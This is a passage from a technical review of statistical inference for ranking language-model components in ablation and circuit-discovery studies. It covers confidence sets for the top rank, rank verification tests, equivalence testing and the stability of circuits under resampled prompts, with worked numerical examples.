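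*Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties* (Xie, Singh and Zhang, 2009) addresses the same failure by using a smooth version of the rank and a nonstandard bootstrap. An ordinary rank counts the competitors with higher scores, so it jumps by a whole place when two nearly equal scores change order. *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) reports that the smooth-rank intervals cover the true ranks better than conventional ones under ties and near ties, but depend on a smoothing parameter that the researcher must choose with care.

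The simple count is still useful. Hall and Miller show that in large samples the standard bootstrap finds the right range of possible ranks even where it gets their probabilities wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, layer 3 would come first in fewer than one redraw in 20,000, so the count quickly narrows the contenders to layers 7 and 8. With two contenders, twice the runner-up's share of first places is approximately the two-sided p-value for the gap, which gives 0.48 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.025 at 0.95. A leader therefore needs 97.5% of the first places for its lead to be significant at the 5% level, while a share of 90% corresponds to p = 0.20.

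### Sets that contain the most important component

A confidence set for the top rank is a list of components built to contain the truly most important one with a stated probability, usually 95%. The researcher builds it by testing whether each component could be the most important and keeping those that the test does not rule out.

The classical version is multiple comparisons with the best, which Hsu and others developed in the early 1980s. For each layer *j*, it tests the hypothesis that no other layer has a larger true effect. The researcher drops layer *j* if its estimated effect is more than *c* standard errors of the gap below that of the top-ranked layer. For a single comparison, *c* would be 1.645, the one-sided 5% value. But with twelve layers, the best one is compared with eleven others, any of which could rank above it by chance. If all twelve had equal true effects, a threshold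 of 1.645 would wrongly drop a given layer in 26% of studies. Raising *c* to 2.48 reduces this to 5%.

The value 2.48 requires normally distributed averages, equal standard deviations, and the same correlation between every pair of layers. Without the last two assumptions, the researcher can give each comparison its own standard error and use a Bonferroni correction for eleven comparisons, which raises *c* to 2.61.

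At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each gap is 0.028, so a layer stays in the set if its effect is at least 0.52 − 2.48 × 0.028 = 0.45. Layers 7 and 8 stay, and layer 3, at 0.41, drops out. Multiple comparisons with the best also gives an interval for each layer's lead over the best of the others. The intervals are −0.050 to 0.090 for layer 7, −0.090 to 0.050 for layer 8, and −0.180 to 0 for layer 3. An upper end of zero means the layer is not ahead of all the others.

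When components tie exactly for most important, Kim and Ramdas distinguish three guarantees for a confidence set. Weak coverage means the set contains at least one of the tied components 95% of the time. Pointwise coverage means each tied component has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. Uniform coverage means the set contains all of them 95% of the time. Suppose layers 7 and 8 are tied, no other layer is close, and the researcher compares only these two with one-sided 5% tests. Each layer drops out in 5% of studies, so pointwise coverage holds, but the set contains just one layer in 10% of studies. A set with one member is therefore weaker evidence of a unique leader than a reader might assume from the 95% level.

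Kim and Ramdas aim for pointwise coverage and split the prompts so that each layer is tested against only one rival, which avoids the correction for eleven. To test layer 8, the researcher uses one half of the prompts to find its strongest rival, either the layer with the largest average effect or the one with the largest lead over layer 8 in standard errors. The researcher then runs an ordinary one-sided paired test on the other half to check whether this rival has a larger average effect than layer 8, and removes layer 8 from the confidence set if the test rejects at the 5% level. Because the rival was chosen on separate prompts, a bad choice reduces power but doesn't raise the error rate.

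The method requires independent prompts and little more than a finite variance. It allows arbitrary ties and very strong correlations, so it suits ablation data. Kim and Ramdas also prove that no valid method can reduce the gap needed to reliably exclude a layer by more than a constant factor. This gap is of order 1/√*n* when few other layers are close to the best, and grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number when there are many.

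In the example, the result depends on the split. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5, the set consists of layers 7 and 8 in about 80% of random splits, and layer 3 remains in about 15%. At a correlation of 0.95, layer 8 drops out in 46% of splits. Trying several splits and keeping the one with the smallest set would invalidate the guarantee, so the split has to be fixed in advance.

Using all the prompts both to choose the rival and to test against it would make the ordinary test invalid. Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, avoid relying on a single split of the prompts by combining cross-validation with an idea from differential privacy, which limits how much one data point can affect a published result. They compare each component with a weighted average of its rivals, giving much more weight to those that did best on the other folds. The weights change smoothly,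 so no single prompt has much influence on them, and the test statistic is approximately normal even with many ties.

Their theory assumes bounded data, and the researcher has to set the steepness of the weights. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the effects' covariance matrix to stay away from zero. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that this condition can fail when the candidates are highly correlated. With equal variances and a common correlation ρ, the smallest eigenvalue is σ²(1 − ρ). In the example, that is 0.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.008 at ρ = 0.95. It would reach zero if two layers had identical effects on every prompt. In Kim and Ramdas's simulations, the method did not always control its error rate and sometimes had much less power than their own method.

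The method is still easy to run. The R package *Argmin Inference over a Discrete Candidate Set* (2025) computes the confidence set from a table with one row per data point and one column per candidate. A table of per-prompt ablation effects has this form.

### Intervals for every component's rank

Researchers who publish a full ranking may want a range of plausible ranks for each component, not only a list of candidates for first place. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, point out that bootstrap and Bayesian intervals fail to cover the true ranks under ties and near ties. The alternative is to test differences between pairs of components and count the results. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe this method in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. Mogstad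 and co-authors had already developed it for more general data.

If the tests show that *a* layers have a larger effect than layer 8 and *b* have a smaller one, layer 8 can rank no higher than *a* + 1 and no lower than 12 − *b*. These bounds are correct if all the significant results behind them are correct, so the researcher has to control the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among the relevant tests. The relevant tests are a layer's eleven comparisons with the others if the researcher wants the rank of that layer alone and chose it in advance, but all 66 pairwise comparisons if the intervals must hold for all twelve layers at once. Intervals that hold for all twelve layers also give a set of candidates for the top rank, which consists of every layer whose interval includes 1.

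Testing layer 8 alone gives a different result from testing all layers at once. At a correlation of 0.5, layer 8 leads layer 3 by 0.09, or 3.18 standard errors. Testing layer 8 alone takes 22 one-sided tests, two for each rival, and the Bonferroni threshold is 2.84 standard errors. The lead exceeds this threshold, and the interval for layer 8's rank is 1 to 2. For all layers at once, Tukey's test, the standard method for comparing every pair among several averages, requires a lead of 3.27 standard errors, so layer 8 is no longer distinguishable from layer 3.

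| Layer | Effect | Rank interval, all layers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.52 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2 to 3 |
| the other nine, if all at 0.10 | 0.10 | 4 to 12 |

Layers 7 and 8 are still the only candidates for first place, but three layers are candidates for the top two places.

Tukey designed his method for independent estimates with normal errors. It also works when all layers are equally correlated, provided the researcher uses the paired standard error. If the researcher uses only the layers' separate standard errors, the method assumes the estimates are independent and requires a gap of 0.131 to separate two layers, whatever the true correlation. Layer 3 trails layer 7 by only 0.11, so it would become a third candidate for first place.

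*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) adapts rank intervals to rankings of a machine-learning model's input features by how much its predictions depend on them. Some methods measure this dependence by scrambling one feature and recording the loss of accuracy, which closely resembles an ablation. For a model of bicycle rentals, samples of 50 observations produced one ranking 69% of the time and the same ranking with two features swapped 29% of the time.

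Neuhof and Benjamini's procedure runs a one-sided paired t-test in both directions for every pair of features, then corrects for the number of tests with either Holm's procedure or Min-P. Holm's procedure applies the Bonferroni threshold to the most significant result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Min-P estimates the threshold by resampling, which accounts for dependence among the tests. In their simulations, the procedure's intervals became shorter than those from Tukey's method as the correlation between features increased. A naive bootstrap of the ranks did not keep its stated coverage under all conditions. The procedure's intervals covered all true ranks in nearly 100% of simulations, although the target was 90%, so they are longer than necessary. Coverage can still fail when a few observations have extremely large values.

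In the example, Holm's procedure gives the same intervals as Tukey's method, and its threshold for comparing layers 8 and 3 is still about 3.3.

### Testing the winner against the runner-up

Often the researcher wants to claim only that the top-ranked component really is the most important. Hung and Fithian (2016) prove in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that an ordinary two-sided test of the winner against the runner-up is enough to support this claim, with no correction for the number of candidates.

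One example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters, Ted Cruz 214, and Marco Rubio 151, with ten more options behind them. If Trump and Cruz were tied, the number of Trump supporters among their combined 490 would behave like the number of heads in 490 fair coin tosses. The two-sided p-value is 0.006, so Trump's first place is verified. The lower end of the same test's confidence interval puts Trump's support 7.5% above Cruz's, and this is also a valid lower bound on his lead over everyone else. Repeating the test down the list until a comparison is not significant verifies the first four places.

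No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary because the winner has to pass every comparison. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good as the winner or better, and the winner can pass only if the comparison with that rival gives a false positive. Additional rivals can't make passing easier. The two-sided threshold of 1.96 accounts for choosing the winner after seeing the data. If two components are tied, either could come out ahead, and each has a 2.5% chance of leading by that much. When layers 7 and 8 are tied and the others are far behind, the test gives a false winner in 5% of studies. When all twelve are tied, it does so in about 7 studies out of 10,000, because one layer rarely leads all the others by so much.

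Hung and Fithian also suggest raising the error level by a factor of *k*/(*k* − 1) for *k* candidates, reasoning that the best one sometimes wins. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* objects that Hung and Fithian do not handle ties for first place properly. With two tied components, the level would rise from 5% to 10%, and the test would wrongly name a winner in 10% of studies. Researchers studying near ties should therefore keep the ordinary level.

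The other condition is that the errors are symmetric across candidates, which for normal averages means equal standard errors and equal correlations between every pair. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, show that the test can falsely verify a winner when the variances differ, since the rival hardest to rule out may then be a noisy component further down the ranking. They correct the test for independent estimates with unequal variances, and Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, extends it to any covariance. Sood proves that the winner is verified if its lead over each rival exceeds 1.96 standard errors of that gap. The full test can verify a winner that fails this check, but the two are equivalent when the estimates are independent or equally correlated.

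The runner-up test can verify a first place that another layer could easily hold. Suppose that, in the example, layers 7 and 8 have a correlation of 0.95, but layer 3's effects are independent of theirs and have a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 0.40. Layer 7 leads layer 8 by 2.24 standard errors, enough to pass the runner-up test. Its lead of 0.11 over layer 3 is only 0.76 standard errors, because layer 3's average is so imprecise, and Sood's test gives a p-value of 0.45. Unequal standard deviations are likely in ablation studies, where one component may act on a few prompts and another on all of them, so the researcher should check all eleven gaps.

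Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply such tests to feature importance in two ways. One procedure tests the top rank, then the second rank, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The other tests whether the *K* top-ranked features are the true top *K*, in any order, for a *K* chosen beforehand. It requires every feature inside the group to be significantly ahead of every feature outside it. Goldwasser and Hooker also give versions for researchers who keep sampling until the ranking is verified, with thresholds that account for repeated testing.

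Goldwasser and Hooker assume independent scores. This is cautious in the 12-layer example, where positive correlation makes the true standard errors smaller. Assuming independence raises the standard error of every gap to 0.040, and the p-value for layer 7 against layer 8 is 0.62, so the procedure verifies no ranks. If the researcher had chosen *K* = 2 beforehand, the closest comparison would be layer 8 against layer 3, with a p-value of 0.024. The test would then verify that layers 7 and 8 are the two most important, but not their order. The simultaneous rank intervals left layer 3 as a candidate for second place because they have to cover the ranks of all twelve layers at once.

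### When the test and the confidence set disagree

| Procedure | Threshold in standard errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple comparisons with the best | 2.48 | layers 7 and 8 | layers 7 and 8 |
| Bonferroni set | 2.61 | layers 7 and 8 | layers 7 and 8 |
| Split-sample set | 1.645, on 100 prompts | layers 7 and 8 in most splits | layer 7 alone in 46% of splits |
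| Simultaneous rank intervals (Tukey) | 3.27 | layers 7 and 8 | layers 7 and 8 |
| Winner against runner-up | 1.96 | not verified (p = 0.48) | layer 7 verified (p = 0.025) |

At a correlation of 0.5, none of the methods determines whether layer 7 or layer 8 ranks first. At 0.95, layer 7 leads by 2.24 standard errors. The test against the runner-up verifies layer 7 as the most important layer, but three of the confidence sets still include layer 8.

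Both results are valid at their stated level, and they differ because a confidence set's guarantee covers every layer. If layer 8 were the best, a 95% set would have to include it in at least 95% of studies, whatever the effects of the other eleven. The threshold therefore has to allow for eleven rivals, any one of which could lead layer 8 by chance. The runner-up test's guarantee covers only the layer that came first, and that layer must beat all its rivals at once. Most of the set's allowance is unnecessary in this example because ten of the twelve layers are far behind, but the Bonferroni threshold does not depend on how far behind they are.

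Sood concludes that simultaneous methods are inadmissible for verifying a winner among more than two candidates. His test verifies the winner whenever Tukey's does, and in some other cases too, with the same limit on errors. This advantage applies only to the claim that the winner is the best. If the test doesn't verify the winner, the researcher learns only that first place is unresolved, whereas a confidence set can still narrow twelve layers down to two.

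A researcher should choose between a test and a confidence set before seeing the results. If each has a 5% error rate and the researcher reports whichever gives the more definite answer, the combined error rate can reach 10%. With equal standard deviations and all correlations equal to 0.95, we would accept that layer 7 is first if the researcher had planned the runner-up test or Sood's version. If the researcher had planned a confidence set, it would contain layers 7 and 8.

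All these procedures also need independent prompts. If the prompts come from a few templates, the researcher has to cluster standard errors by template and keep all prompts from the same template together when splitting or resampling the data.

### Showing that two effects are practically equal

At a correlation of 0.5, the gap between layers 7 and 8 has a p-value of 0.48. The 95% interval for the gap extends to 0.075, so this result does not show that the layers matter equally. With only twenty prompts, even a true gap of 0.11, the size of layer 7's measured lead over layer 3, would reach significance in fewer than one study in four.

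An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the layers differ by at least the indifference margin. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of whether the gap is below the margin and one of whether it is above minus the margin. If both are significant, the researcher concludes that the layers are practically equal. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and the margin.

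With a margin of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for the difference between layers 7 and 8 runs from −0.027 to 0.067, so the test does not show equivalence. At a correlation of 0.95, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.035, so layer 7 is significantly ahead of layer 8, but the difference is within the margin and the two layers count as practically equal.

The ordinary equivalence test assumes that the researcher chose the two layers beforehand. A runner-up picked from eleven candidates probably has an estimate that is too high, so its distance from the winner looks too small and equivalence is too easy to claim. Intervals that hold for all 66 pairs avoid this problem. With Tukey's threshold of 3.27, the interval at a correlation of 0.95 runs from −0.009 to 0.049, which is still just inside the margin.

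The margin must be fixed in advance, since almost any two layers are equivalent if it is large enough. With a fixed margin, a study of reasonable size can establish a near tie. For two layers chosen beforehand, with a correlation of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, about 550 prompts give an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the layers are exactly tied. If the true gap is 0.02, the same chance requires about 1,100 prompts, while an 80% chance of showing that layer 7 is ahead requires 3,140.

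## What happens to rankings when the prompts are resampled

The methods in the previous two sections use one sample of prompts to calculate how much the ranking could change on another. Several research groups have measured the change directly by drawing new prompts, or resampling the old ones, and repeating the analysis. Most compare which components appear on each list. Few compare the order or count how often each component ranks first, though a ranking can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another.

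### Sets, orders and first places

The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten components that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Two sets of equal size with an index of *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their components, so two such sets with an index of 0.56 share 72% of them.

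Rank correlation compares complete orders. Spearman's version is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where *k* is the number of components and *d* is the difference between a component's two ranks. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for unrelated ones.

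First-place frequency is the share of samples in which a component ranks first. It is unreliable in a near tie if the samples are bootstrap redraws, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Suppose two researchers each run the 12-layer study on their own 200 prompts. The true effects are 0.52 for layer 7, 0.50 for layer 8, 0.41 for layer 3 and 0.10 for each of the other nine layers. Every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.5.

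| Measure | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| Same layer ranks first | 64% of the time |
| Jaccard index of the top two | 1.00 |
| Jaccard index of the top four | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.58 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.44 |

The researchers almost always agree on the top two layers, but they often disagree about which is first. The rank correlations are modest because the nine weak layers come out in random order, which doesn't affect which layer is first. Swapping layers 7 and 8 lowers Spearman's correlation only from 1 to 0.993, so two rankings can have a very high correlation and still differ on the top layer. The Jaccard index depends on how many top layers the researcher includes. The top two are stable because layer 8 is well ahead of layer 3, but the top four vary because nine layers are tied for fourth place.

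### Redrawn, fresh and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of circuits in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. In subject-verb agreement, it chooses a singular or plural verb. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year.

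The researchers scored the edges and selected a circuit for each of eight model-task combinations, then repeated both steps on 100 bootstrap datasets. They also tried fresh datasets and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts.

The researchers estimated edge effects with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, because measuring them exactly would have taken too much computation. GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run on every prompt. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. It multiplies the change a patch would make to an edge's activation by the slope of the metric with respect to that activation. EAP-IG averages this slope over several points between the original and the corrupted input.

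Gradient estimates are noisier than exact effects. With basic attribution patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts often exceeded the mean. That ratio of standard deviation to mean is at least twice the typical ratio for the exact effects in the first section.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
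|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
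| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models. GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge, which leaves only the comparison on IOI. On the original IOI prompts, the circuit had 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in Llama-3.2-1B. If the bootstrap circuits were about the same size as these, two typical ones shared 16 of 20 edges in GPT-2 small and four of seven in Llama.

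### Why the bootstrap circuits agree least

The overall means for the three conditions cover different combinations of task and model. On the five combinations that all three share, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the difference is larger than in the overall means.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap figure to limited sample size, and take the higher figures as a sign that the general mechanism persists when the prompts change. But a fresh dataset is also a limited sample, so circuits found on it should vary for the same reason.

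Suppose an edge enters the circuit when its average score exceeds a fixed cut-off. If its true score is exactly at the cut-off, two fresh datasets give different results on whether to include it half the time. Two bootstrap redraws give different results only a third of the time, because they share the sampling error of the original dataset. If the true score is two standard errors from the cut-off, the results differ more often between redraws (11% of the time) than between fresh datasets (4%), because the edge's score in the original dataset may be closer to the cut-off than its true score.

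When the true scores are evenly spread around the cut-off, these differences cancel out, so redraws and fresh datasets of the same size change the same number of edges on average. Sampling noise alone could explain the difference between 0.43 and 0.75 only if the fresh datasets were roughly eight times as large as the original.

The bootstrap and fresh-dataset conditions probably differed in some other way too. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, it averaged 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on fresh datasets. The circuit from the original prompts already had an error of 0.65, so redrawing the prompts did not cause the high error. On Greater-Than, the errors were similar in both conditions, but the bootstrap circuits still agreed less. The cause of the lower agreement remains unclear, and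 the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 is not a reliable measure of sampling noise.

Borderline edges could explain the low overlaps between circuits. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters. Méloux and colleagues note that this would happen if several distinct circuits met the selection criteria equally well, but they cannot rule out that a few borderline edges were responsible. Under the same assumptions as above, about seven edges of a 20-edge circuit would have to lie within one standard error of the cut-off to produce GPT-2 small's index of 0.67 on IOI. That is more than a few, but it is plausible when the scores are noisy and there are tens of thousands of candidate edges.

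The selection procedure can also magnify small changes. It keeps only edges that form a connected path, so losing one borderline edge may remove others that depend on it.

Nobody has yet tested this explanation on these circuits. A researcher could count how often each edge enters the circuit across the 100 redraws. If the explanation is correct, edges with high scores will be in nearly every circuit, and only those near the cut-off will be in some circuits but not others.

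### The same prompts with different settings

Méloux and colleagues published such counts for an experiment on GPT-2 small and the Greater-Than task, but that experiment varied the settings as well as the prompts. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The edge from the MLP block of layer 10 to the output was in 91.5% of circuits, and the edge from the MLP block of layer 9 to that of layer 10 was in 89.1%. These figures show how often each edge was in a circuit, so they don't show which edge had the highest score.

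Another experiment kept the prompts fixed and used seven configurations to find circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It compared each circuit with the median circuit, the one most typical of the seven. On Greater-Than, the lowest index was 0.086, for a configuration that aggregated the scores by their median instead of their sum and patched in corrupted activations instead of mean ones. On IOI, the lowest was 0.071.

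These indices are low partly because the circuits differ in size. The Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one.

Changing only the patching method on Greater-Than gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571 (16/28), so all 16 edges were also in the 28-edge circuit. Most of the disagreement therefore came from using the median.

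The index can be even lower when one method selects all of the other's edges and many more. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, one estimator selected 448 edges and the standard method selected seven. Their index was 0.016, the value it takes when all seven edges are among the 448. To find out whether two methods agree on the most important edges, a researcher should therefore compare lists of the same length.

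Different circuits often performed about equally well. On Greater-Than, six of the seven configurations had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20. On IOI, all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the instability there is among circuits that mostly fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

The selected edges also changed with the strength of the intervention. When the researchers corrupted the inputs of GPT-2 small with Gaussian noise at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between circuits was most variable at about 0.2.

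### A steadier way to score edges

Some of the disagreement between samples may come from the gradient estimates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared EAP-IG with a new method, CEAP, on the same three tasks. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from a dataset of about 10,000, found a circuit from each, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits.

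Both methods move the input from its corrupted to its original version in *K* small steps (200 in these experiments). If *a*ₖ is the activation at step *k* and *g*ₖ is the slope of the metric with respect to it, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad S_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average slope, whereas CEAP multiplies each step's change by the slope at that step, a quantity called conductance. The scores are equal if the activation changes by the same amount at every step. Otherwise, EAP-IG can rank two edges in the wrong order.

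Wu and colleagues give an example in which two branches of a network contribute 2/3 and 1 to the output. EAP-IG scores the weaker branch higher, by a ratio of 10 to 9, because that branch's activation changes most where the output does not respond to it. This error comes from the formula, so collecting more prompts of this kind would not correct it. Wu and colleagues also prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is the sum of the branches' contributions.

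CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Wu and colleagues attribute CEAP's greater stability to its better scoring rule. This is plausible, but their theorem does not prove it, because the theorem concerns the correct order for one pair of inputs, not how the scores vary across prompts. Four samples are also few for measuring stability, and the six indices are not independent, because each sample contributes to three of them.

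### How an average over templates can produce a tie

In the same study, Wu and colleagues selected a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt template. They shared many edges within each group but almost none across groups.

They compared the circuits for two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. When they applied the circuit from the senators prompt to the teachers prompt, the wrong verb form became more probable than the right one. With the opposite swap, the right form was still more probable.

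The separation was less extreme in a set of small models trained on code, where circuits from different templates had average indices between 0.21 and 0.45. Two random sets of edges the same size as these circuits, about 5% of all edges, would have an index of about 0.03.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task on which GPT-2 small's circuits separated sharply. They also scored edges by averages over whole datasets, which can agree even when the circuits for individual prompts differ.

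This kind of average can be nearly equal for two components whose effects differ greatly on every template. Suppose the 200 prompts in the 12-layer example come from two templates, 100 from each, with the following effects.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Layer 8 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.42 | −0.38 | 0.02 |

Suppose that within each template, the two layers' effects each have a standard deviation of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.5. Layer 7 leads by 12 standard errors on template 1, and layer 8 leads by 11 on template 2. The average gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of 0.025, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the layers are about equally important.

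With enough prompts, the researcher could establish which layer has the higher average, but the answer would depend on the mix of templates. If 45% of the prompts came from template 1 instead of 50%, layer 8 would lead by 0.02.

If the two templates are a sample from a larger population of phrasings, the uncertainty is much greater. Their gaps of 0.42 and −0.38 give a standard error of 0.40 for the average over templates, however many prompts each template has. The problem is easy to see when the paired differences are listed separately for each template.

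Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. An average over a stated population of prompts is still well defined, but it may not describe how the model handles any particular prompt.

They also show how dividing by the full model's response can distort an average. They measure a circuit's quality on a prompt by how far the ratio of its response to the full model's is from 1. On one prompt, this distance was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit. The most extreme values tended to occur where the full model's response was close to zero.

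A few such prompts can also determine which component ranks first in ablation studies that report each effect as a fraction of the model's total response. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the responses over all prompts before dividing.

### Using the bootstrap to select edges

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used resampling to choose edges in a competition for circuit-finding methods. Some edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others, so they seemed to help the model on one sample and hurt it on another. Across ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and for 6.5% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

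Their filter redraws the dataset ten times, scores every edge each time, and keeps an edge only if a 95% interval for its score lies entirely on one side of a threshold. They calculate the interval as

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where μₑ and σₑ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over the τ redraws.

This interval is about a third of the correct width, because the standard deviation over bootstrap redraws already estimates the standard error of the score and should not be divided by √10. With a threshold of zero, an edge with no true effect would pass the filter more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. With more redraws, the interval would shrink towards zero width and even more of these edges would pass.

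The filter still improved one of the competition's two scores. The performance score rewards edges that improve the model's performance, and the other score rewards circuits that match the full model's behaviour, good or bad. On the validation data, adding the filter improved the performance score in all six combinations of model and task, but made the match with the full model worse in four.

Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a new selection algorithm, which improved the performance score on the test data in four of the six cases. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that another team instead merged the scores from three versions of attribution patching.

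An edge can have a stable sign without having a stable rank. In the 12-layer example, the effects of layers 7 and 8 are both about 18 standard errors above zero, so both would pass a correct version of this filter on practically every sample, but their order would remain uncertain.

### Peak layers, features and heads

A researcher can also record which component has the largest effect on each prompt, before averaging. Venkatesh (2026) did this in *Negative Before Positive* for layers in three small language models, using activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts with good news and 100 with bad news. The good-news effect typically peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the network, and the bad-news effect 14% to 27%.

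The difference between the two groups was highly significant in all three models, but the peaks varied from prompt to prompt. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen good-news prompt peaked in a later layer than a randomly chosen bad-news prompt only 75% to 81% of the time, counting ties as half.

Venkatesh chose a layer for further experiments by taking the median of the 100 peak layers. The median layer may not have the largest average effect. If half the prompts peaked in layer 3 and half in layer 13, the median would be layer 8, where no prompt peaked.

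The share of prompts on which a component ranks first also differs from the share of samples in which it ranks first. If the effects of layers 7 and 8 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, layer 7 has the larger effect on only 52% of prompts but the larger average effect in 76% of samples of 200 prompts. The two components in the first section have equal averages, but the steady one ranks first on 90% of prompts.

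Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested the stability of a much longer ranking. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers ranked about 32,000 features of a small Qwen model by how much more active they were when the model wrote in a particular philosophical style. They then resampled the data 500 times, and every feature they discuss in detail as a main result ranked in the top 50 every time.

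This is strong evidence that these features belong in the top 50, but it does not establish their order. The order also depends on the choice of score, since the feature with the largest raw difference in activation did not rank first on the standardised score used for the ranking. The ranking measures activity, and ablating an active feature may have little effect.

Researchers often say that a result holds "across seeds", where the seed can control the prompts, as in the study by Li, Khargonekar and Shen, or the training run, as in the jet-tagger study.

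| Study | What it ranks or selects | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | edges, by gradient score | 100 bootstrap datasets | mean Jaccard index 0.56 |
| Wu and colleagues | edges, by gradient score | four samples of 1,000 prompts | CEAP at least as stable as EAP-IG |
| Nikankin and colleagues | edges, by sign and size of gradient score | ten samples | 6.5% and 9.1% of edges change sign |
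| Venkatesh | layers, by patching effect | the individual prompt | peak layer varies widely |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | features, by difference in activation | 500 bootstrap datasets | main features always in the top 50 |
| Li, Khargonekar and Shen | attention heads, by attribution score | order of symbols in the prompts | Jaccard index 0.56 for the least similar sets |
| Jet-tagger study | attention heads, by zero ablation | training run | same top six, in varying order |

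## What happens when the ablation method or the trained model changes

New prompts change only the estimates of the components' effects. A different ablation method or a new training run changes the true effects themselves.

### What each method measures

| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | How much worse is the model if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? |
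| Mean | its average output | How much does the model need the part of the output that varies between prompts? |
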